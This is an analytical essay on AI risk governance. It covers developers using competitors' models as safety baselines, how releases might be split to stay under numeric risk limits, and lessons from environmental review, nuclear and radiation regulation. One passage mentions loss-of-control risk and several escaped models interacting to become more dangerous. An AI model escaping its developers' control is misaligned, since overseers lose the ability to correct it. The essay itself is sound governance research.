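Anthropic justifies its 2026 policy by arguing that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on the careful developer's research being worth more than the example it would set by pausing. That is hard to test, and every company has an incentive to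 believe it about itself.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk, because assessors can give two models the same test and see which one helps an attacker more. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Australia's national science agency, makes a similar argument about organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. The correct answers may be unknown, delayed or too expensive to collect, so comparing the old system with the new one is more practical.

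In their setting, the old process is often one that people have long regarded as safe, so matching it is reassuring. But a frontier model released four months ago has no such record, and finding that its successor is no worse is little reassurance if nobody knows how dangerous the first one was.

Comparisons can also direct scarce testing effort to the models that need it most. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits and continuous monitoring, for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. Models that match the frontier would get standardised tests, and models well below it would get lighter checks. But the frontier keeps rising, so a model that would have needed outside audits in 2025 could qualify for the lightest checks two years later.

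Other industries also use marginal risk, usually in a way that makes things safer. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard for new railways rises as railways improve. Williams and colleagues contrast this with competitor baselines in AI, arguing that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest parallel they find is virus research, where one more laboratory working with a virus that others already handle may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

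### What company policies say about competitors

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models as a baseline.

| Company | Comparison with other models | Date of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without equivalent ones | May 2025, replaced in February 2026 |
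| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | September 2025 |
| Meta | Treats a model as "critical" only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Considers the ability a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | February 2025 |
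| Amazon | Considers the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools | February 2025 |

The six clauses differ greatly in strength. Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly foresaw weakening their own safeguards. Amazon's example of an existing tool is internet search, so its baseline may not include other AI models. Meta's clause could have the widest effect because it turns the but-for test into a threshold, so two equally dangerous models from different companies could both stay below "critical". Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

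OpenAI attached the most conditions. It promised to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn, but it still lets the least careful company set the minimum for everyone else. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

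The clause probably still stood in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was still judging its next model, Astra, by the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause. OpenAI had by then decided to rewrite the framework, so the clause may not survive. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a broader statement that adopting its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it kept the narrower one on security. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon may have revised their policies since Williams and colleagues compared them in October 2025.

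Anthropic has dropped its clause about competitors, but the idea behind it now has a larger role. In 2023 the company would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024 its policy allowed lower safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, on the ground that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be "small". Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit the company to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

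Observers see this as a major retreat. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the main change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did so first. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating its AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

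The new policy makes marginal arguments more visible. If Anthropic judges that the absolute risk from the industry's AI systems is high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own marginal contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge significant absolute risk in its reports, even where the marginal risk is limited.

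These duties depend on Anthropic's own judgement that industry-wide risk is high. The policy also defines a marginal analysis as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but which risks are unavoidable depends on who is assessing them. A competitor's risk is unavoidable for Anthropic, but a government could require both companies to improve their safeguards.

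According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice seems to allow comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to protect its weights from theft. They find it less clear whether a company may use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse or accidents.

### When a competitor's model does not excuse a weaker safeguard

A company that uses a competitor's model as its baseline has to know how capable the model is, how well its safeguards work, and whether lowering its own safeguards would raise the total risk. Mistakes about the competitor, such as overestimating the model's capability or overlooking some of its safeguards, tend to make the company wrongly conclude that its own safeguards make no difference. Competitors keep some safeguards secret, and companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with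 stricter protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. Developers have sometimes tested one another's models, which could reduce these errors.

Even a perfect assessment of the competitor's model would not be enough to tell whether the total risk stays the same. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for this in cases of deliberate misuse: attackers must know about the competitor's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two questionable and the last unlikely to hold.

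Suppose 100 people who want to cause serious harm use a company's popular chatbot, and only 40 of them would find a competitor's less protected model and manage to run it. If the company weakens its safeguards to match the competitor's, the number of these people with access to a dangerous model rises from 40 to 100, even though the two models are equally dangerous and one was already available. The 40 who could use both might also combine them, using each for tasks the other does badly.

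The argument for a competitor baseline is weaker still for accidents and loss of control. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, regardless of what other models exist. Loss-of-control risks can also add up across models, and Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped models might interact and make one another more dangerous. A competitor baseline is therefore a poor guide to these risks and is most defensible for misuse by skilled attackers who know the market well.

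### One company's share of the total

The small size of the industry also limits how far a company can excuse its own risk by pointing to competitors. There are between three and ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts. If their risks are similar and add up, each company's marginal risk is between a third and a tenth of the total. If the industry-wide risk were 1% a year, each of ten companies would be responsible for about 0.1%, ten times a limit of 0.01%.

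This calculation fails when the risks are large. If five developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 96.9%. Removing one lowers it to 93.8%, so each developer's marginal risk is only 3.1 points. The five marginal risks add up to 15.6 points, which leaves 81 points not assigned to any developer. If the other four developers each had a 10% chance instead, the same developer's marginal risk would be 33 points. A developer's marginal risk therefore shrinks as its competitors become more reckless. A flaw shared by all the models also lowers each model's marginal risk, since removing one model leaves the flaw in the others.

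Some courts have rejected this kind of excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without working there, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable for failing to protect the worker. An AI company that introduced a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor might be in a worse position, since the original safeguard would show that the company had foreseen the danger.

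### Counting models that competitors have not released

Koessler and colleagues also warn that if baselines include the models a company expects its competitors to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose two companies each have a model that would raise the yearly chance of an attack by 0.05 points, and the same attackers would use either. If each company assumes the other will release, both calculate a marginal risk of zero. Both then release, the chance rises by 0.05 points, and neither company reports the increase. If each had assumed the other would not release, both would have calculated a marginal risk of 0.05 points, and a limit of 0.03 points would have blocked both releases.

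Two companies could each claim that their release adds no risk because they expect the other to release a similar model. Each forecast helps make itself come true, so comparing it with what happened wouldn't expose the error. A rule could let companies count only models that are already available, but the company that released second could still claim to have added nothing. A regulator who saw both plans could assess the two releases together.

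Some commitments in Anthropic's 2026 policy also depend on what other developers do, but in a way that favours caution. The company says it aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. If several companies made this promise, each one's restraint would give the others a reason to show restraint. But a company would need good information about its competitors' safeguards before it had to act, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough.

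## Project splitting in environmental review

Regulators have to decide whether to assess two related plans together. American courts have heard environmental cases on this question for fifty years, because developers can often avoid a full review by splitting one project into several small ones, a practice called segmentation.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 US law, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of an action before taking it. The action can be the agency's own project, such as a logging road, or its approval of a private project, such as a gas pipeline. The agency usually starts with an environmental assessment, a fairly short study of whether the effects will be significant. If they will be, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, which describes the harm in detail and compares the project with alternatives. Otherwise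 it publishes a "finding of no significant impact" and may go ahead.

A full environmental impact statement can hold up a project for years. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act, found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Suppose officials would consider clearing 500 acres of forest significant, but not clearing 150. A developer who wants to clear 600 acres can avoid a full statement by applying four times to clear 150. Each short study covers one piece, so nobody considers whether a different route would have spared the forest. Once built, the first piece also becomes a reason to build the next.

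### Connected actions, cumulative impact and independent utility

The Act doesn't specify how much an agency must cover in one statement, so the courts had to decide. Hapke (1985), an article on the case *Thomas v. Peterson*, describes two early tests. Under the commitment test, an agency must study a whole programme if the first steps would in effect bind it to the rest. In 1973 the appeals court in Washington applied this test to a federal programme for breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. It ordered a statement on the entire programme because officials could no longer judge the later steps without bias after such large early investments.

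The independent-utility test came from highway cases. In one, Iowa had a 20-year plan for nearly 2,000 miles of road and applied for federal money for seven of those miles. Opponents wanted an environmental impact statement on the full plan, and the trial court ordered one on a 14-mile stretch. The appeals court thought a study of such a tentative plan would cost a lot and reveal little. It ruled that a study of one segment was enough if the segment would be useful without the others, and sent the case back because the 14-mile stretch did not meet that test.

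Hapke, a government lawyer, points out that a court could require one environmental impact statement or allow several, depending on the test it chose. One appeals court required a single statement for a series of timber sales, though each sale arguably made sense alone. Another allowed separate statements for the two phases of a dam project because the first phase was feasible without the second.

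In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations that told agencies to study "connected actions" in one environmental impact statement. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not proceed without another, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification. Agencies also had to group proposals whose combined effects would be significant, and they could group similar proposals that shared a time or place.

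The regulations also defined cumulative impact as the effect of a project added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. The connected-actions rule determined which projects an agency had to study together, but the agency had to consider cumulative impact even when it studied a single project. For example, if an unrelated company had already drained half the wetlands in a valley, an agency reviewing a new pipeline there had to take that into account.

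### Four cases

In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court limited what opponents can demand. Environmental groups wanted a single environmental impact statement on coal mining across the Northern Great Plains, which spans parts of four states. An appeals court sided with them because it found that the government was contemplating a regional plan. The Supreme Court reversed because the National Environmental Policy Act requires a statement only when an agency makes a proposal, and every proposal so far had been local or national. Without a regional plan, nobody could predict how much mining there would be.

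However, the Court added that when several coal proposals with cumulative effects on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, the agency must consider them together. A developer that submits its plans one at a time, each after the last is approved, may therefore avoid a joint review that it would have faced if it had submitted them all at once.

In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, considered a road and timber sales that depended on each other. The Forest Service wanted to build a gravel road into a roadless part of an Idaho forest so that it could sell the timber there. It assessed the road alone in February 1981, then each timber sale separately, and found no significant impact each time. No study covered the road and the sales together, although the area adjoined a protected river and lay in a recovery corridor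 for the endangered grey wolf.

The court required a single statement covering both the road and the timber sales. According to Hapke, it reasoned that the sales could not proceed without the road and that nobody would have built the road without the sales. The Forest Service's cost-benefit analysis counted timber as the road's only significant benefit. The Service objected that the sales were too uncertain to study in advance, but the court replied that if they were certain enough to justify the road, they were certain enough to assess. The court also worried that building the road first would tip the decision towards sales the Service might have rejected at the outset, because selling timber was the only way to recover most of the road's cost.

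The D.C. Circuit's *Taxpayers Watchdog, Inc. v. Stanley* (1987) reached the opposite result. Los Angeles had planned an 18.6-mile subway and completed a full environmental impact statement for it. When federal funding shrank, the city decided to start with the first four miles. A methane explosion on the planned route then forced it to redesign the rest. Opponents argued that the four miles were only the first leg of a larger system and that a separate review of them would be inadequate.

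The court agreed that the city had always intended a larger system, but it approved the separate review. It considered whether the segment had logical end points, had substantial independent utility, left alternatives open, and avoided committing federal money to later stages. The four-mile segment met all four conditions. It linked the main railway station with other transport lines and would cut the time needed to cross the business district by a quarter. The city was still considering four extensions, any of which could start from the same line.

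The D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014) is the case closest to a series of AI releases. Tennessee Gas upgraded the eastern part of an old pipeline by laying a wider pipe beside it. It submitted the work to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission as four projects, and the Commission reviewed each one separately. Environmental groups challenged the approval of the third, the Northeast project.

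| Project | New pipe | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line | About 130 miles | Approved in May 2010, finished in November 2011 |
| Northeast Supply Diversification | 6.8 miles | Application filed in November 2010 |
| Northeast | 40 miles | Application filed in March 2011, approved in May 2012 |
| MPP | 7.9 miles | Application filed in December 2011 |

The Commission defended the separate reviews by arguing that the company had found separate customers for the capacity each project added. The judges replied that by this reasoning the company could have proposed the pipeline in hundred-yard sections, as long as it had a contract for each. All the gas passed through all the sections. The projects also depended on one another financially. The first 130 miles added 350,000 units of daily capacity, while the 40 miles of the Northeast project added 636,000, about six times as much per mile. The company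 explained that the earlier, more expensive work had made the later expansion cheap.

Tennessee Gas said it had not known that it was beginning a series of projects. The court accepted that this might be true but thought it irrelevant, because the connections between the projects were obvious by the time the Commission reviewed the third one. The court gave much more weight to timing, writing that if the company had finished the first project ten years earlier, the gap would have supported treating the projects as independent.

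The court also ruled against the Commission on cumulative impact. The Commission had described the other upgrades as temporary disturbances separated by time and distance, but the groups calculated that the four projects together had permanently removed 628 acres of forest. According to the court, a proper analysis identifies the area affected, the project's effects there, other actions affecting that area and their effects, and the total impact if the effects accumulate. Judge Brown would have decided the case on this ground alone, and Judge Silberman, who joined the whole opinion, thought it the stronger ground. The cumulative impact ruling would have applied even if the four projects had been independent.

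### Splitting on purpose

These tests concern how projects work, not why a developer divided them. Judges therefore do not have to establish bad faith, but deliberate splitting can succeed. Hapke cites a New Jersey case in which a developer split a wetlands development in two to avoid a full statement, and the court upheld a finding of no significant impact for the first half. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Macht v. Skinner* (1989) summarises a case in which Maryland kept parts of a light-rail line free of federal money, clearly to escape the Act. The court refused to halt construction, partly because the segment had logical end points and would be useful without the rest.

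A numeric limit on AI risk would raise the same difficulty, since a regulator can rarely tell why a company has released an upgrade in stages. A test based on function avoids the question of motive but will allow some deliberate splitting.

### The European rule

European law reached a similar rule through size thresholds. A 1985 directive required an assessment of any project likely to have significant environmental effects, but let each country set the threshold for many types of project. Ireland required assessments for peat extraction of 50 hectares or more, new forests above 70 hectares, and some other land-use changes of 100 hectares or more. The European Commission sued, which led to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999).

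The Commission argued that small projects could do serious damage in sensitive places and that many small projects could do it together. In the Burren, a limestone area rich in rare plants and ancient remains, a survey had found 59 new sites where landowners had cleared a total of 256 hectares. The sites averaged just over four hectares each, far below the 100-hectare threshold. At Clonfinane Bog, a company began extracting peat in 1994 without an assessment because its site was under the 50-hectare threshold. By the time anyone raised the question of an assessment in 1996, the site had grown past that threshold.

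Ireland's forestry rule already partly addressed this problem. Applicants had to count any adjacent land they had planted in the previous three years, so one owner could not plant 60 hectares each spring and stay within the 70-hectare limit. But the rule counted only the applicant's own planting. The Commission objected that several owners could together plant an entire conservation area if each stayed within the limit. Thirty owners with 70 hectares each could have covered all 2,097 hectares of Pettigo Plateau, one of the bogs in the case.

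Ireland replied that the Commission had not shown that anyone had abused the thresholds, but the Court ruled against Ireland without requiring evidence of abuse. The environmental news service edie reported that the Court accepted the Commission's charge that such thresholds ignored cumulative effects and would let developers avoid assessment by splitting projects. According to the summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the danger is that all projects of a certain type may escape assessment even though together they are likely to have significant effects.

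The Court later applied the principle to transport. In 2004 it rejected Spain's argument that a 13-kilometre section of a long-distance railway was too short to need an assessment, and in 2008 it warned Madrid against dividing the rebuilding of its ring road into separate projects. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a collection of the Court's rulings, has a separate heading for project splitting.

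The European rule is broader than the American test of independent utility. In the Burren, each clearing was useful to its owner without the others, so an American court looking only for connected actions would probably have allowed separate reviews. The European Court considered the combined effects, as an American court would when assessing cumulative impact.

### The American retreat

The United States has since withdrawn much of this protection. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the presidential order on which the 1978 regulations were based. The Council withdrew the regulations that April and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. It had already dropped cumulative impact from the regulations in 2020 and restored it in 2022.

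The Supreme Court narrowed the Act itself in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway out of an oil-producing basin, but the D.C. Circuit blocked it because the federal railway regulator had not fully studied the extra oil drilling at one end and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, it held that the regulator did not have to consider upstream and downstream projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, and that courts must give agencies substantial deference in such cases.

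The main argument for the retreat is that reviews delay projects. The regulator's statement on the railway ran to more than 3,600 pages, and opponents could still stop the project by pointing to something it had left out. In 2023 Congress had tried to speed up reviews by setting page limits and deadlines, including two years for a full statement. *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope*, a commentary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the majority opinion as a sharp rebuke to lower courts that had interfered with agencies' choices about what to study.

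Defenders of the retreat also argue that agencies shouldn't have to judge matters outside their power. A railway regulator cannot license or forbid an oil well, so it could not usefully act on a study of drilling. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the outcome mainly for this reason and did not join the majority's broader opinion.

Critics answer that if every agency studies only what it controls, no agency studies the combined effects. One agency approves the railway, others approve the wells and the refinery, and each finds its own part acceptable. *Supreme Court Holds That Agencies Have “Substantial” Discretion*, a commentary from the law firm Foley Hoag, warns that the decision could weaken reviews as well as shorten them. Shorter reviews may also save less time than they seem to if officials learn of the combined damage only after construction, when repairs cost more.

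Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* argues that it makes little new law. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, a Harvard Law School analysis by Kranz and Perls (2025), argues that it narrows what agencies must review, at a time of substantial uncertainty about the whole process. The decision may have only a modest effect on segmentation. The four pipeline upgrades overlapped in time and joined end to end, so they were hardly "separate in time or place".

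The loss of the regulations probably matters more. The judges in the pipeline case relied on text that the Council has since withdrawn, and a challenger today would have to rely on the Act, older decisions and the agency's own procedures. As of late 2026, the Act is still in force, and so is the Supreme Court's rule about proposals pending at the same time, which the Court based on the Act. But there no longer appears to be a government-wide definition of connected actions or cumulative impact, and an agency that reviews related projects separately has a better chance of winning in court than it had in 2014.

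### Three AI releases under the independent-utility test

NEPA doesn't apply to an ordinary AI release, because a private company needs no federal permit to release a model. Applying NEPA's tests to AI is therefore an analogy, not an established legal view. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Development of Logical Project Termini* (1993) gives the clearest version of the independent-utility test. A road project should be usable, and worth its cost, even if nobody builds anything else in the area. It should not force further construction or close off options for later projects. The equivalent condition for an AI release is that it would make sense, and would be safe to leave as it is, if no other release followed.

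Suppose a company releases an update that corrects errors in its model's arithmetic. Customers benefit at once, without the company releasing anything further, so the update passes. Repairs to safeguards pass even more easily. Under the highway guidance, officials can choose almost any end points for a safety improvement, such as straightening a dangerous bend, and don't have to expand the project because other bends also need work. A company that has found a new jailbreak should likewise be able to fix it without reviewing its whole product line.

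The problem with applying the test to software is that it would let a company review each update alone, since nearly every update is useful without the next one. The twelfth update in a year may depend on all the earlier ones, but the first does not depend on the twelfth. Similarly, an extension of the Los Angeles subway would have needed the first four miles, which were useful without it.

A cumulative-impact analysis would still show when a series of updates exceeds a risk limit. If the company's models already carry an annual risk of 0.008% and each update adds 0.001 percentage points, the third update brings the total to 0.011%, above a limit of 0.01%, even though each update adds only a tenth of that limit.

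Developers often train a small, cheap model on answers generated by a large one, a method called distillation. Suppose a company trains a very large model that is too expensive to sell and uses it only to produce training material for three smaller models. The large model corresponds to the logging road in the Idaho case, and the smaller models correspond to the timber sales. The smaller models could not exist without the large one, and the company would not have paid for the large one without them. Under that case's reasoning, the company should assess all four models before it trains the first. If it had budgeted for revenue from the smaller models, it could not claim that they were too uncertain to assess.

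But if the company also sells the large model at a profit, that model would be worth building without successors, so it has independent utility and each smaller model becomes a separate project. The danger may be the same in both cases, because a hidden flaw can pass from the large model to the smaller ones whether or not the large one makes money. The independent-utility test depends on economic independence, and economically independent models can still share a cause of failure.

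The commitment test is more useful here. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a training run will find it hard to judge impartially whether to release the model, much as the Forest Service would have found it hard to leave the timber standing beside a finished road. An assessment before training would come when changing plans would still cost the company little.

A company may offer a model first to a few vetted testers, then to business customers and finally to the public. The equivalent in the highway guidance is staged construction, where officials should evaluate related improvements as one project and may then build it in sections as money allows. Likewise, a company that intends a public release from the beginning should assess that release at the beginning.

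Suppose the model carries an annual risk of 0.001% with vetted testers, 0.006% with business customers and 0.012% with the public. If reviewers at each stage look only at the increase, they see 0.001, 0.005 and 0.006 percentage points, so all three stages pass a limit of 0.01 even though the full release exceeds it. Reviewers would also find it harder to refuse the last stage once business customers depended on the model and the company had advertised it.

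A company may instead have good reason to stop at the first stage. If it gives a model with strong hacking skills only to security firms, and their repairs justify the cost, the restricted programme has independent utility and the company can assess it alone. The programme must also leave the company's options open, as the four-mile subway did. The company can withdraw access through its own servers but can't withdraw published weights, so a first stage that includes publishing the weights should count as the full release.

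Reviewing the whole plan early also has a drawback, because the company knows least about the model at that point. Environmental agencies deal with this by "tiering", writing a broad statement on a programme and then shorter assessments of each step that build on it. A developer could do the same by estimating the risk of the planned public release, then updating that estimate at each stage with the testers' findings.

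### How far the analogy goes

Developers can benefit from splitting both environmental projects and AI releases, for the same reasons. They face a fuller review only above a threshold, they decide what counts as one project, and effects that fall below the threshold separately can exceed it together. The pipeline company divided its work into four projects, and only the reviewing agency's judgement could have stopped it from dividing the work into forty.

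NEPA requires agencies to study and disclose environmental harm but doesn't limit it. The Commission could have found that the four pipeline projects would destroy 628 acres of forest and still approved them. Splitting a project under NEPA helps a developer save time and avoid publicity, but under a numeric limit on catastrophe risk, it might keep a product from being prohibited. Developers would therefore have a stronger incentive to split, and the wording of the rule would matter more.

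In environmental cases, a public agency also makes the final decision about which projects to review together. The Commission had the pipeline applications in its files, and opponents could comment and then sue. An AI company usually decides for itself which of its changes to assess together, and outsiders may not know what it plans to release next.

Lawsuits would be a slow remedy for AI in any case. Opponents first complained about the splitting of the pipeline review in November 2010, and the court ruled in their favour in June 2014, after the company had built all four projects. A company that releases six models a year would release more than 20 in that time.

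The pipeline cases also differ from AI in that judges could start from a particular strip of forest and list everything that affected it. Models have no location, so it would make more sense to start from a type of harm. For biological attacks, an assessor could estimate how much the new model adds to the danger, list the other models that could help the same attackers, and estimate the total. These are nearly the same steps the courts use for cumulative impact, although the estimates would be much less certain than a count of acres.

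Models also replace one another, which pipelines and roads seldom do, so adding up the risk from every release can overstate the total. The Commission made a similar argument when it called the effects of the earlier pipeline work temporary, and it lost because its own record did not support the claim. An AI company could support the argument better by showing that it had switched off the old model, but this would not work if it had published the model's weights.

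The Irish forestry rule may be a better model for preventing splitting than independent utility, even though the Commission found fault with it. A similar rule for AI would add up the increases in risk from all of a company's releases over the previous three years and require a full assessment once the sum exceeded a threshold. Nobody would have to decide whether the releases depended on one another or why the company had divided them. With a threshold of 0.01 percentage points and monthly updates that each added 0.001, the eleventh update would trigger an assessment.

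Counting each company's added risk over three years would still leave gaps. A company that added 0.003 points a year would add 0.009 in any three-year period but 0.06 over 20 years. Five such companies would together add 0.045 points every three years without a full assessment, just as thirty landowners could have planted the whole of Pettigo Plateau.

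## How nuclear, radiation and space regulators limit totals

A rule that limits the total increase over three years still lets a company's risk rise indefinitely, provided it rises slowly. Nuclear regulators avoid this by looking at a plant's total risk as well as the increase, so a plant with a high risk is allowed to add less risk than one with a low risk. Radiation regulators limit the total dose one person may receive and set a lower limit for each source. Space regulators combine the hazards of one launch under a single limit, but they don't add up the risk from many launches or falling satellites.

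### Nuclear plants: a permitted increase that depends on the total

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors. Operators often want to change a plant after it is licensed, for instance by testing some pumps less often. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how the agency judges changes that need its approval and may add risk. Operators don't have to follow the guide, but the NRC accepts its method.

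The NRC's main measure is core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the reactor's fuel. Operators estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of equipment failures, human errors and outside events. The NRC adds the contributions from fires, floods, earthquakes and other hazards, so a plant has one total instead of a separate allowance for each hazard.

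| Added core-damage frequency per reactor-year | Plant's total | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | Any | Treats the test for added risk as met |
| Less than 1 in a million | Usually no need to calculate it | Considers the change |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Must be below 100 in a million | Considers the change |
| More than 10 in a million | Any | Doesn't normally consider the change |

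A second measure covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before emergency services can protect people nearby. Each of its thresholds is a tenth of the corresponding threshold for the first measure, and a change must satisfy both measures.

Suppose a plant's core-damage frequency is 60 in a million per year. Its operator wants more time to repair a backup generator while the reactor runs, which would add 4 in a million. The NRC would consider this change because the new total, 64 in a million, is below 100. The plant's frequency of large early releases is 3 in a million, and the change would add 0.2. That increase also falls in the middle band, and the total stays well below 10. Reviewers would then check things the figures may not reflect, such as whether the plant still has independent backups and enough safety margin.

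The same change would fail at a plant whose total was already 98 in a million. At the first plant, nine such changes would bring the total to 96, and a tenth would fail because it would bring the total to 100, which is not below the limit for the total. A limit on each change alone would allow the tenth and all later ones.

An operator near the line can lower its risk first, for example by protecting its pumps from floods. It can also combine related changes in one request and count decreases in risk against increases. The NRC restricts such trades, so an operator can't offset extra risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst steam-generator tube, with improvements against rare ones, such as earthquakes.

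The lowest band could let an operator split a larger increase into small ones. A plant at 100 in a million couldn't normally add 4, but its operator could divide the change into five parts that each add 0.8, because the NRC considers increases that small without requiring a calculation of the total. After 100 increases of 0.8, the plant would be at 180 in a million.

The NRC's main defence is a running total. Ideally, the risk model behind each new request already includes the effects of earlier changes. If it leaves any out, the NRC asks the operator to list them, with how much each one changed the risk, which equipment it affected, and what the operator promised to justify it. If there are signs that a plant is well above 100 in a million, the NRC expects the operator to focus on lowering the risk, even when the proposed increase is tiny. But the guide has no numeric limit on the sum of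 small changes, so it is up to reviewers to stop a long series of them.

Operators can also make some changes without asking the NRC, and these don't appear on the list. They enter the total only when the operator updates its risk model to match the plant as it now runs. An AI company that kept a running total would need a similar routine for minor updates that aren't reviewed individually.

The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory allow larger increases in risk and still protect the public adequately. It permits only small ones because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to frontier AI.

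These bands appear to have survived the recent overhaul of American nuclear regulation, since an NRC list from April 2026 still gives the 2018 version of the guide as the latest. Other rules are changing, however. In June, the NRC (2026) endorsed an alternative, risk-based method for deciding which changes an operator may make without approval. In August, it sought comments on *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide on new ways of measuring a plant's risk. The same month, it held public meetings on *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a proposed rule that follows a 2025 presidential order. In one part of the proposal, the NRC seeks what it calls "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for safety assessments, so the bands may yet change.

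### Several reactors on one site

The guide's figures are per reactor, but many sites have several, and one event can damage more than one of them. In 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted.

Suppose a site has four reactors, each with a core-damage frequency of 50 in a million per year. For each reactor, 10 of the 50 come from a flood that would damage all four. The chance that at least one core is damaged in a year is then 4 × 40 + 10, or 170 in a million, which is well above the 100-in-a-million line even though each reactor is at half of it.

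The shared flood makes a larger difference to the chance of several accidents at once. If the four reactors were fully independent, the chance that two or more suffered core damage in the same year would be about 0.015 in a million. With the shared flood it is at least 10 in a million, more than 600 times as high. Core damage at several reactors could release several times as much radioactive material as damage at one, and would overstretch the emergency crews. Assessing each reactor alone gives a chance of 50 in a million with or without the shared flood.

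A per-reactor figure can also understate the risk from that reactor. The risk model may assume that operators could borrow a generator from the reactor next door, but a flood could disable both reactors' generators. An AI company makes the same mistake if it assesses each model on the assumption that its monitoring system will catch misuse, when all its models depend on that system.

### Radiation: a limit for the person and a lower one for each source

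The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts, issues recommendations that most countries use as the basis of their radiation rules. Its 2007 recommendations set a dose limit of 1 millisievert a year for each member of the public. The limit applies to the person's total dose from all regulated sources, excluding natural radiation and the person's own medical treatment.

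A regulator can't enforce this limit by checking one hospital or power station, because no operator knows what dose its neighbours receive from other sources. The ICRP therefore recommends a dose constraint, a lower figure that applies to a single source when its operator plans its work. For radioactive waste disposal, it recommends a constraint of no more than about 0.3 millisieverts a year. Planners apply the constraint to a representative person, someone whose habits and location put them among the most exposed.

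If three sources each gave a neighbour 0.3 millisieverts, the total would be 0.9, which is within the limit, but a fourth would raise it to 1.2, which is over. The constraint therefore works only if few people live near more than three sources that all operate at their maximum. That is usually a safe assumption, because doses fall with distance and most sources stay far below their constraint. It would be much less safe for AI, because one attacker can use every company's models from anywhere. Proposals to cap the AI industry's total risk must also decide how many sources to plan for.

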